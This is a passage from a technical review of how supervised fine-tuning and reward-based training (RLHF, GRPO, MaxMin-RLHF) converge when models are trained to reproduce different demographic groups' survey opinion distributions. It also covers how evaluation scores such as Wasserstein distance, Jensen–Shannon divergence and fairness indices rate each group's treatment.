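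Several replacements add a penalty for distance. Number Token Loss, as *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes it, penalises the squared difference between the correct digit and the model's probability-weighted average digit. If the correct digit is 6, a model that puts half its probability on 5 and half on 7 therefore incurs no penalty. A second version avoids this problem by using the Wasserstein distance. Both versions treat each digit separately, so they penalise an error of one in the first decimal place as much as an error of one in the second, although the first error is ten times as large.

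*Decoding-based Regression* (2025) defends using plain cross-entropy to train models that write numbers. This makes sense at the minimum of the loss, where the model writes exactly the right digits and it no longer matters how far off a wrong digit would be. But the paper's setup uses one token per digit and blocks invalid tokens, and it warns that ordinary language models may do worse without those conditions. Any model will also fall short of the minimum on questions it hasn't seen, where a loss that penalises near misses less than large errors should help.

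### Stopping early and limited capacity

Developers usually stop training before reaching the minimum, when the loss on held-back questions stops improving. This leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the target. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on full distributions. On OpinionQA, the chat version started much further from the survey, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.308 against 0.173 for the base model. After training, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.109 for the chat version and 0.106 for the base model. On the General Social Survey, the chat version was still further away after training, at 0.148 against 0.121.

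With majority labels, stopping training early reduces the error somewhat. If training stopped when the model gave A 90% and split the rest evenly, the distances for X, Y and Z would be 0.30, 0.70 and 0.80, against 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90 at the minimum. On a new question, such a model may also spread its probability because of uncertainty about which answer is most popular, and this spread can be mistaken for disagreement among respondents.

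Singh and colleagues compared training on majority labels with training on full label distributions, both with early stopping, using language inference, politeness and image data. Models trained on majority labels overfit sooner. Training on full distributions reduced the forward KL on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its results table shows reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%. The models were small classifiers on top of fixed text or image features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole language model.

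Early stopping can hurt small groups even when every group has its own prompt and target, because a group's weight in training still affects how fast the model approaches that group's target. If only a tenth of the examples are about one group, the model may still be far from that group's answers when the average loss levels off. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SubPOP closed 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting error and the survey's sampling error for each group. They suggest that the gains were even because SubPOP allocates examples equally across groups, though they didn't test an unequal allocation.

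A low average loss can hide this problem. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) uses in work on diffusion models, limits total variation distance to at most √(KL/2). For the model that answers 40/40/20 for X, the forward KL of 0.09 gives an upper bound of 0.21, and the actual distance is 0.20. If the population-weighted average KL is 0.01 and all the error falls on Z, then Z's KL is 0.10 and its distance could be as high as 0.22.

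Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a model can't distinguish the names of Y and Z, so it treats the two groups as one. With population weights, it converges to their weighted average, about 17/40/43, which is 0.13 from Y and 0.27 from Z. Z is twice as far from the average because it has half Y's weight.

The amount of data seems to matter more than the size of the model. Suh and colleagues got 72% to 78% of the full improvement from a quarter of SubPOP's training set, and the Wasserstein distance was still falling when they reached the full set, at a similar rate for all three models they tested. They estimate that Mistral-7B, which reached a distance of 0.096, would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. Sampling error alone accounts for 0.031. The estimate extends a trend line far beyond the data, but it suggests that even the best-designed baseline stays well above the zeros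 in the first row of the table.

### Fine-tuning as imitation learning

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) treats writing as a series of decisions, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Supervised fine-tuning is then behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which the model copies what an expert did in each situation. For survey data, the experts are the respondents. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains on that. Sun shows that minimising the fine-tuning loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence between the expert's complete outputs and the model's.

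A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the model trains only on text the expert wrote but continues its own text in use, so one mistake can lead to situations it never saw in training. Errors can compound this way when a model writes a series of percentages, but not when it picks an option letter, which is a single decision. If the model starts X's string with 0.70 when the target was 0.60, the next two numbers should add up to 0.30, and X's training string contains no example of that.

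Sun's framing also lets a developer choose another divergence, such as reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions to give Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ). Forward KL heavily penalises a model for leaving out an answer that people gave, while reverse KL penalises it for giving answers that people rarely gave. Researchers therefore call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links supervised fine-tuning to forward KL and reinforcement learning to reverse KL. For free text, the expert's probabilities are unknown, so Sun proposes training a second network to tell expert outputs from the model's. Surveys publish the share of people who gave each answer, so a developer could compute either divergence directly.

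Forward KL (the mass-covering loss) and reverse KL (the mode-seeking one) are both zero when the model matches the target, so neither removes minority answers if the model can represent the target. A language model choosing among three letters can represent any split. Singh and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that, for a target of 60/30/10, reverse KL is lowest when the model puts everything on the first answer. Reverse KL is 0.51 at that point. The two losses' minima differ when the model can't represent the target, a condition that *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) states explicitly.

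An unconditioned model is restricted to one output for all three groups, but reversing the KL divergence changes that output only slightly in this example. Minimising the population-weighted forward KL to X, Y and Z gives 47/33/20, while minimising the reverse KL gives 46/37/17. Reversing the divergence increases the distance from Z by 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. By comparison, replacing the pooled label with the mixture changes that distance by 0.40, and then naming the group changes it by another 0.50.

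## What reward-based training converges to on the same data

Supervised fine-tuning converges to the weighted average of the targets that share a prompt. Reward-based training has no targets to average, and where it converges depends on what the reward measures, how strongly a penalty holds the model near its starting point, and how the algorithm estimates the direction of each update. Depending on those choices, training on group X's 60/30/10 split can produce a model that reproduces the split exactly or one that always answers A.

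### The optimum with a KL penalty

For one question, let rₖ be the reward for answering option k, πₖ the probability the starting model gives that option, and qₖ the probability after training. The usual objective is to maximise

Σₖ qₖ rₖ − β KL(q‖π)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference. Without the penalty, the objective is a weighted average of the rewards, so it is highest when all the weight sits on the best-paid option. With the penalty, the derivative with respect to each qₖ must equal the same constant, because the probabilities have to add up to one. That gives rₖ − β ln(qₖ/πₖ) = constant, and therefore

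qₖ = πₖ exp(rₖ/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take this formula from the paper that introduced DPO.

Reward models normally put their scores on a scale where exp(rₖ) is proportional to the share of people who would choose option k. (With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring the first are exp(r₁ − r₂).) A reward model that had learned X's opinions perfectly would thus score each option at the logarithm of its survey share, give or take a constant. With β at 1, the formula then multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the survey shares:

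| Starting model (A/B/C) | β | After training on X's exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 60/30/10 |
| 60/30/10 | 1 | 78/20/2 |
| 98/1/1 | 1 | 99.3/0.5/0.2 |
| Even split | 0.1 | 99.9/0.1/0 |

In the second row, supervised fine-tuning has already matched X exactly, and reinforcement learning with a perfect reward makes the model worse. This happens because the survey shares enter the optimum twice, once through the starting model and once through the reward.

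The third row is a model that has nearly finished training on the pooled majority label A. If a developer then trains it on Z's reward, with β still at 1, it still answers A 92% of the time, although only 10% of Z chose A. A weaker penalty would let it move away from the old label, but no value of β produces Z's 10/20/70 split, because matching the ratio of A to B takes a β of about 0.13 and matching the ratio of A to C takes about 0.30. Srewa and colleagues also start PPO from a model trained on the pooled label, but their model writes out whole lists of scores, so these figures don't transfer directly to *APPA*.

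### Preference collapse and the matching remedy

Xiao and colleagues built their argument on this formula. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, maximising the reward alone produces a model that always gives the first. The KL penalty prevents that, but it pulls the model towards the reference model rather than the 51/49 split. The bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Earlier work had mostly attributed the bias to the reward model, either because it reduced varied preferences to one score or because it overfitted.

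The extreme case is called preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two responses a probability of zero, multiplying by the reward term leaves it at zero, whatever people prefer. In sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reference versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B very often put nearly all the weight on one response, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Response length may explain some of this, since the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the text gets longer. Length shouldn't matter for lettered survey answers, which are all equally long, but a model fine-tuned on single answers also starts with nearly all the weight on one answer.

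Stopping training early reduces the bias without removing it, and swapping the KL divergence for a related measure doesn't help either. The remedy Xiao and colleagues propose drops the reference and maximises

Σₖ qₖ (rₖ − ln qₖ)

The added term is the entropy of the model's answers, which rewards spreading them out. They prove that, among regularisers that depend only on the model's own probability for a response, this is the only one, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, that reproduces the reward model's preferences for every possible reward. If rₖ is the logarithm of the survey share pₖ, the objective equals −KL(q‖p), the negative of the reverse KL from the previous section. Its maximum is at q = p, which is also where supervised fine-tuning on the full distribution converges.

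The remedy initially failed on free text. OPT-1.3B trained with it had a perplexity above 2,300, against about 7 with the standard penalty. Perplexity rises as a model assigns lower probability to each token of its own text, and a value in the thousands means gibberish. The entropy term probably caused this by spreading probability over all possible strings, almost all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy term only for responses to which the reference model assigns reasonably high probability, and used the standard penalty for the rest.

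With that change, the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The Llama figures are for a β of 1. At a β of 0.1, the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33, a much smaller drop. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, the same as if the model always chose a response to which the reward model gave a 21% chance. None of these experiments used survey data, where a question with three lettered options avoids the problem of meaningless strings.

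### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons from all groups averages their preferences before reinforcement learning begins. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model's loss is lowest when its predicted preferences equal the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the population. The algebra is the same as for the SFT mixture because reward models also train on a cross-entropy loss.

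Suppose people choose between two options in proportion to their group's survey shares. Members of X then prefer A to C 86% of the time, members of Y 40% and members of Z 12.5%. Weighted by population, A wins 69% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A about 0.8 higher than C. Seven in eight members of Z would choose C, but the score is the same for every group, so PPO will push the model towards A for everyone.

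Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4 playing annotators who had one of two preferences. They trained a single reward model on the combined comparisons and changed the ratio of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

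At 10:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority was below the 0.5 expected from guessing. More often than not, it ranked the response the minority disliked above the one they liked, so PPO would train the language model against that group's preferences. Most of the loss in accuracy had occurred by 2:1, a milder imbalance than the 7:1 between X (70%) and Z (10%).

They also prove a lower bound on what a group loses when a model optimises the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences move further from everyone else's. They present this as an impossibility result for training on a single reward. However, the bound measures the loss against a model optimised for that group alone, and supervised fine-tuning without group names also falls short of that model.

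Computing rewards from survey tables avoids averaging across groups, because each group has a separate score. But the rule that combines these scores can hurt small groups just as much as averaging does.

### Combining the groups' rewards

Suppose the model writes out a distribution q, and each group's reward is one minus the total variation distance between q and the distribution of that group's answers. Without a strong KL penalty, training converges to the string with the highest combined reward. This is also a kind of collapse, but it is harmless because a single string can state the share of every answer.

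The obvious way to combine the groups' rewards is to average them, weighted by population. For our three groups, this average is highest when the model gives X's 60/30/10 to everyone. If q moves a distance d away from X's distribution, X's reward falls by d, which lowers the average by 0.7d. By the triangle inequality, the distances to Y and Z can each shrink by at most d. Those groups have a combined weight of 0.3, so they can raise the average by at most 0.3d, and any move lowers it overall. The same argument works whenever one group has more than half the weight, whatever the other groups think.

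The reward-based model's distances to X, Y and Z are then 0, 0.40 and 0.60, compared with 0.13, 0.27 and 0.50 for the SFT mixture of 47/33/20. It therefore matches both smaller groups less closely than supervised fine-tuning does, even though its reward uses the full distribution of every group. This result comes from the distance measure in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. If the reward used squared differences between the shares, the best output would be their weighted mean, which is the SFT mixture.

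Giving each group equal weight removes X's dominance, but Y's own 20/50/30 and the equal-weight SFT mixture of 30/33/37 then both have the lowest possible average distance, 0.27, even though Y's distribution is 0.40 from both X and Z. A model trained on this reward could end at either, and it can't score higher on the reward than the SFT mixture does.

The minimum rule uses only the reward of the worst-served group. It reaches 0.30, the limit for any model that isn't given the group, with outputs such as 35/25/40. The output 30/30/40 also keeps X and Z at 0.30 and lowers Y from 0.25 to 0.20, but the rule scores both outputs the same because Y isn't the worst-served group. Under either output, the distance for X, the majority group, is 0.30, up from 0.13 under the mixture. Supervised fine-tuning can also reach 30/30/40 if about 36% of the training examples come from X, 21% from Y and 43% from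 Z.

Between the average and the minimum lies a family of log-sum-exp rules:

(1/α) ln Σ w exp(α r)

The sum runs over groups, w is a group's weight and r its reward. As α approaches zero the formula becomes the weighted average, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. (Large positive values favour the best-served group.) With population weights, the rules score three possible outputs as follows:

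| Rule | X's 60/30/10 | SFT mixture 47/33/20 | 30/30/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.860** | 0.805 | 0.720 |
| α = −1 | **0.834** | 0.798 | 0.719 |
| α = −5 | 0.714 | **0.759** | 0.716 |
| α = −10 | 0.605 | 0.699 | **0.714** |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.500 | **0.700** |

The highest score in each row is in bold. At α = −1, the rule still scores the majority's preferred output highest, and at α = −5 it scores highest the output that supervised fine-tuning already produces. A paper that reports only "we aggregated the groups' rewards" omits a choice that can change Z's distance from 0.60 to 0.30.

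### The MaxMin-RLHF experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the minimum rule to language models in 2024, in a small experiment on GPT-2. They created two artificial groups of film-review readers. The majority group supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier. The minority group supplied the other 20% and preferred short reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb reviews, trained one reward model on the combined preferences and then ran PPO. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

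The alternative method learns a separate reward for each group. When the groups are unlabelled, the algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best fits that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. Each round of PPO then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model on that group's reward. The resulting model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

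This apparent solution to the minority problem comes from an unusually easy task. A review can be both positive and short, so the model could satisfy the minority while taking little from the majority. Survey options, however, exclude one another, so each percentage point moved from A to C helps Z only by taking something from X. No aggregation rule can eliminate the 0.60 gap between the two groups' answers.

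The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as both annotator and judge. On one dataset, the minimum-rule model beat the original model 57.8% of the time by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model scored 56.0% and 45.0% when the reward data was a 10:1 mixture of the groups, and 55.9% and 52.6% when the mixture was 1:1. The balanced mixture is the fairer comparison because the reward models behind the minimum rule also learned from equal numbers of users. Against it, the minimum rule gains only two to three points for each group, so balancing the data may well account for most of the benefit. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about seven points.

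### What groupwise distortion guarantees

A model that knows which group it is serving doesn't need to compromise between groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves what such a model can achieve when it learns only from comparisons.

Their measure is distortion. Suppose each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A group's distortion is the average utility of the best fixed distribution over responses for that group, divided by the average utility the trained model gives it. A value of 1 means the model does as well as that benchmark. Comparisons reveal which response a person prefers but say little about how strongly, so some distortion is unavoidable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had found the best possible bound for a whole population:

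(b/2) × (eᵇ + 1)/(eᵇ − 1)

Here b measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. The bound is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.07 at b = 4, and it grows without limit as choices approach perfect consistency, because a slight preference and a strong one then produce the same choices.

Brodkey and colleagues show that, as the number of comparisons grows, one model can meet this bound for every group on a list at the same time. The groups may overlap, and each user supplies only one comparison. Their algorithm keeps a distribution for each group and mixes them for users who belong to several. The number of comparisons needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so a group with 0.7% of the population needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as a group with 70%. Brodkey and colleagues also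 prove that no algorithm can improve the bound in the worst case, although distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response.

The guarantee concerns utility, so a model can have low distortion for a group without ever giving the group's minority answers. Suppose every member of X gets a utility of 1 from their own survey answer and 0 from the others. Always answering A gives an average utility of 0.60. Copying the 60/30/10 split gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, a distortion of 0.60/0.46 = 1.30. By this measure, a supervised model that reproduced X's opinions perfectly would be substantially worse than one that left out the answers of 40% of the group.

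The experiments suggest that using group membership in training helps the worst-served group. Brodkey and colleagues took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people and simulated one comparison for each training respondent. The average distortion of the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.25 with the same algorithm when it ignored group membership. Choosing among the four coffees uniformly at random got 1.12, so learning from the pooled population was worse for the worst-served group than a random choice. On synthetic ratings of answers to a science question, the figures were 1.07 with group membership and 1.35 without. Both studies trained a table of probabilities rather than a language model, and in the coffee study the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data.

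### Rewards for sampled answers

When a model writes out percentages, a formula can score each output on its own. Single-letter answers are harder to score because no one answer can match a distribution. If the reward for a letter is the share of the group that chose it, the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the most popular answer. To preserve the spread of answers, the reward for each sampled answer has to depend on the other samples for the same question.

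Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study reward-based training on survey data in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The "group" in the title is the set of K samples for one question. The reward for an answer is twice the share of survey respondents who chose it, minus the fraction of the other samples with the same answer. The expected reward equals a constant minus the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the survey's, so it is highest when the two match exactly.

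GRPO nevertheless converges to a different distribution, 100/0/0. With two samples on X's question, if the model draws A and B, A earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and B earns 0.6. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.9, which leaves +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. If both samples are A, each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and subtracting the mean of 0.2 leaves zero for both. The penalty for repeating an answer always falls on both samples equally, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Training therefore favors A whenever it is drawn with a different answer, and nothing offsets this when A is repeated.

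Gao and colleagues prove a general version. For each possible answer, they add its own expected reward to α times the expected total reward of the other samples when that answer appears. Training on the true objective corresponds to α = 1, since an answer should be credited or penalized for its effect on the whole set. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't subtract the average of the other samples' rewards, has α = 0. GRPO has α = −1/(K − 1), so it rewards an answer for lowering the other samples' scores. With ordinary rewards, an answer doesn't affect the other samples' scores, so α makes no difference. The problem therefore doesn't arise when the model writes out a distribution and a formula scores it independently of the other samples, as in *APPA*.

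For the matching reward, the combined quantity for each option is 2t − (1 + α)q, where t is the survey share and q the model's probability. Training stops when this is equal for all the options the model still uses and no higher for the ones it has dropped. With four samples, 1 + α is 2/3. At 95/5/0, A gives 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57 and B gives 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57, while C gives only 0.2 and stays at zero. The same calculation gives the other endpoints for X:

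| Algorithm | Samples per question | Endpoint (A/B/C) | Distance from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100/0/0 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 4 | 95/5/0 | 0.35 |
| GRPO | 8 | 85/15/0 | 0.25 |
| REINFORCE | any number | 80/20/0 | 0.20 |
| Team-GRPO | any number | 60/30/10 | 0 |

With two samples, GRPO gives A for X, B for Y and C for Z, the same result as supervised fine-tuning on each group's modal answer. More samples move GRPO towards the REINFORCE endpoint but never beyond it, so C's 10% disappears at every sample size. PPO should end where REINFORCE does if its critic's only input is the question, though Gao and colleagues didn't train a PPO model.

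Their correction, Team-GRPO, scores each sample by how much the set's average reward changes when that sample is removed. With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the algorithm estimates the missing value from the remaining sample and the rest of the batch. For this reward, ordinary GRPO with four samples would also reach the target if the developer tripled the penalty for repeated answers. With two samples, changing the penalty's size would not help ordinary GRPO, because the penalty cancels out.

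### The test on GlobalOpinionQA

Gao and colleagues checked these predictions on Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt told the model to imagine being a randomly selected adult in a named country and to reply with one letter. They removed "don't know" and refusals, trained on 32,372 pairs of a question and a country, and tested on 1,154 pairs from 510 new questions. Every run used 256 samples per step for 200 steps. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey shares:

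| Model | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The untrained model had an error of 0.197, and REINFORCE lowered it to 0.131. GRPO with two samples raised the error to two and a half times that of the untrained model, and on 97% of test items at least nine in ten of the trained model's answers were the same letter. Stopping early would not have kept the error low, since it was already 0.528 after 50 steps. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as many versions of GRPO do, gave an error of 0.508.

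The most convincing result is the agreement with the theory. Across 13 set-ups, the share of the most common answer correlated at 0.995 with its predicted value, although the measured shares were on average 0.05 lower than predicted. In a simpler test with four fixed options, all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction ended within 0.018 of it, measured by the sum of absolute differences. Poor tuning is therefore very unlikely to explain the GRPO failure with two samples.

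The improvement looks smaller in total variation distance, which falls from 0.330 for the untrained model to 0.239 for Team-GRPO with two samples. Part of the remaining distance is probably sampling noise. If the distance was computed from the same 32 sampled answers per item as the squared error, even a perfect model would score about 0.12 on a question with an even four-way split. The squared-error measure corrects for this noise.

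None of these runs used a KL penalty. Adding one would help GRPO if the starting model had learned full distributions and hurt it if the model had learned the pooled label.

### Separating the objective from the estimator

A reward-based model may differ from an SFT baseline because of its objective or its estimator. The objective determines which output would be best, and the estimator is the calculation an algorithm uses to move towards that output. We can tell which one causes the difference by working out where training would end if every update followed the objective exactly.

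For a named group, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the full distribution, Xiao and colleagues' matching objective and Gao and colleagues' matching reward all have the same best output, the group's own distribution. When GRPO ends at 95/5/0 on that reward, the whole difference from SFT comes from the estimator, and changing the estimator removes it. If the reward is instead the survey share of each answer, the best output is 100/0/0, and a better estimator would only reach it more reliably. The KL penalty is also part of the objective, so the shift from 60/30/10 to 78/20/2 would occur even with perfect optimisation.

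Without group names, the differences come from the aggregation rule. Moving from the SFT mixture's 47/33/20 to 60/30/10 or 30/30/40 changes which groups the model favours. A developer can make the same change in supervised fine-tuning by altering the targets or how often each group appears in the data.

On training questions, reward-based training therefore cannot converge to a better result than a well-designed SFT baseline. It could still generalise better to new questions, where neither method reaches its optimum. Gao and colleagues' test could have measured this, but it included no SFT model, so Team-GRPO's 0.081 cannot be compared with a supervised result.

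## Measuring how well each group is served

Researchers have to score both models against each group's answers to find out whether reward-based training beats a well-designed SFT baseline. Papers use several scores, and the model that serves a group better by one score may do worse by another.

### Four scores for group Z

Take a model that answers with the population mixture, 47/33/20, and compare it with group Z's 10/20/70.

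The Wasserstein distance suits answers with a natural order, because it compares running totals. The model puts 47% on A and 80% on A or B, while Z puts 10% and 30%. The gaps are 0.37 and 0.50, which add up to a distance of 0.87. Srewa and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is the number of options minus one, and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. This gives a score of 1 − 0.87/2, or about 0.57. If the survey had listed the options as A, C, B, the score would be 0.75, so the score means little when the order of the options is arbitrary.

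For unordered answers, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint m between them:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint between Z and the mixture is 28.5/26.5/45, and the divergence is 0.21 with base-2 logarithms, so the score is 0.79. With natural logarithms the same answers would score 0.85. The definition in *APPA* doesn't give the base, so its scores may not be comparable with another paper's.

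Modal match checks only whether the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one. The mixture's top answer is A and Z's is C, so the match is 0. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the share of questions on which the two answers match, and say that this does not measure the spread of opinion within a group.

The Borda score in *APPA* compares rankings. With three options, the top place is worth three points, the second two and the third one, and the model earns the points for a place only if it puts the right option there. Z's ranking is C, B, A and the mixture's is A, B, C. Only B is in the right place, so the mixture earns 2 of 6 points, or 0.33. A random ranking would score the same on average. A ranking closer to Z's can also score lower than a complete reversal. For example, B, C, A only swaps Z's top two answers but scores 0.17,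 half as much as the reversal.

The table applies all four scores to other models from earlier sections:

| Model's answers (A/B/C) | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Modal match | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mixture, 47/33/20 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Equal-weight mixture, 30/33/37 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Always C | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 or 1 |
| Always A (pooled majority label) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 or 0.33 |
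| Even split | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.33 by chance | 0.33 by chance |

(The Borda scores for single answers depend on how the model orders the two options it never chooses.)

All four scores penalise the pooled majority label, which doesn't represent Z as a group, but they treat minority answers differently. Modal match doesn't penalise a model that always answers C, even though that model leaves out 30% of Z's members. Modal match and Borda also give the equal-weight mixture a perfect score, although it chooses C only about half as often as Z does.

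The Wasserstein score penalizes "always C" for the missing answers, but still ranks it above the equal-weight mixture because the mixture puts so much probability at the wrong end of the scale. The Jensen–Shannon score ranks the mixture higher. Srewa and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon as the main score for GlobalOpinionQA and Wasserstein for OpinionQA, so a method could behave the same way on both datasets but appear to protect minority answers on one and neglect them on the other.

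### From group scores to a fairness index

The average alignment score is the mean of the groups' scores, and the minimum is the score of the worst-served group. The population mixture's Wasserstein scores are 0.89 for X, 0.82 for Y and 0.57 for Z, so the average is 0.76 and the minimum is 0.57. Weighting the average by population would raise it to 0.84 and make Z's poor result harder to notice.

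The minimum group score is sensitive to noise. The lowest of 22 noisy scores will usually be below the true minimum, and it is more likely to come from a group with few respondents.

Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index:

FI = 1/(1 + CoV²)

CoV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The fairness index comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination*, a paper on sharing computer networks. For n users, it is the squared sum of their allocations divided by n times the sum of the squared allocations. If 10 of 100 people split all the money equally and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who received any money.

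The index measures how equal the groups' alignment scores are, not how high they are. Three groups that score 0.6 each have an index of 1. If they score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 instead, every group is better served, but the index falls to about 0.99. The networking paper also proves that adding the same amount to every allocation raises the index, so a model can look fairer just by improving equally for every group. For example, scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an index of 0.86, and adding 0.6 to each raises it to about 0.99.

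The index also varies little over the usual range of scores. The same paper shows that the index can't fall below 4K/(K + 1)², where K is the highest allocation divided by the lowest. If every group scores between 0.5 and 0.9, the index is at least 0.92. For the population mixture it is 0.97, even though Z's score is far below the others. A rise from 0.94 to 0.97 can therefore be substantial.

The order of averaging also matters. Srewa and colleagues calculate the index for each question and then average over questions, but they average each group's scores over questions before taking the minimum. Suppose two groups score 0.9 and 0.5 on one question and 0.5 and 0.9 on the next. Both groups average 0.7, which suggests perfect equality, but the index is 0.92. Readers therefore can't recalculate the index from a table of group averages.

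### What a uniform guess would score

A score means little without knowing what an uninformed model would get. In the running example, a model that uses no survey data and splits its answers evenly has an average Wasserstein score of 0.79 and a minimum of 0.70, beating the population mixture on both.

The even split scores 0.92 for Y and only 0.70 for Z, because Y's answers are more evenly spread, so this reference point has to be calculated for each group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the percentages written by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, with the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Mongolia had the second-highest score, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. This is probably because Mongolians' answers are close to an even split and the model's percentages were also fairly even.

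On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues report that a uniform guess has a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the survey. Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning is only slightly closer, at 0.173. They call the uniform guess an upper bound, but the chat version exceeded it, at 0.308.

### Resampling error as the other end of the scale

The survey's own resampling error, 0.031 on average, marks roughly the best distance a model can reach. The two reference points make it possible to express a result as a share of the achievable improvement:

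(0.178 − model's distance) / (0.178 − 0.031)

By this measure, the SubPOP model trained on modal answers closes 10% of the gap between the error of a uniform guess and the resampling error, and the one trained on full distributions closes 49%.

Resampling error should also be estimated separately for each group. After fine-tuning on full distributions, Llama-2-7B was at a distance of 0.159 from Muslim respondents and 0.097 from white respondents. Subtracting the resampling errors of 0.089 and 0.012 leaves 0.070 and 0.085, which reverses the order. But simple subtraction probably overcorrects, since independent errors partly cancel. If the errors combine as squares, the remaining distances are about 0.13 and 0.10, so Muslim respondents are still served worse, but by a smaller margin than in the raw distances.

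Zhao and colleagues limit the problem in their sycophancy study by using a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members answered it. That threshold is low, since the margin of error with 30 respondents is 18 points.

### Scores when the wrong group is named

A model's answers can move closer to every group's answers simply because it learns how people usually answer surveys. To separate this effect from knowledge of a particular group, researchers score the model on one group's answers while its prompt names a different group, or they score a copy of the model trained for a different group.

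Suh and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt names the wrong group, using six levels of education. The fine-tuned model's errors grew with the distance between the named level and the correct one, just as real groups' answers differ more the further apart their education is. The model's errors didn't follow this pattern before fine-tuning. Only two of the six levels were in the training data, so the model had learned something about education in general.

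Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of four models for each of 13 groups of Americans and tested them on questions where the groups' most common answers differ. Before fine-tuning, the models picked a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. Copies fine-tuned on that group picked it 37.7% of the time, and copies fine-tuned on another group picked it 30.3%. Most of the 8.6-point gain was therefore specific to the group. In Cao and colleagues' study, however, most of the gain remained when they named a random country, so most of it did not depend on which country was named.

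### Percentages a model writes and answers it picks

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to demonstrate the gap between stated and sampled distributions. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave the tokens for heads and tails were badly wrong. The results were much closer to the given probability when the model wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

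They found the same problem with real groups' opinions. GPT-4's written percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the groups' answers, closer than a uniform guess at 0.363. The probabilities it gave the option letters were farther away than the uniform guess, at 0.550. How well informed GPT-4 looks about these groups therefore depends on which of its outputs is measured.

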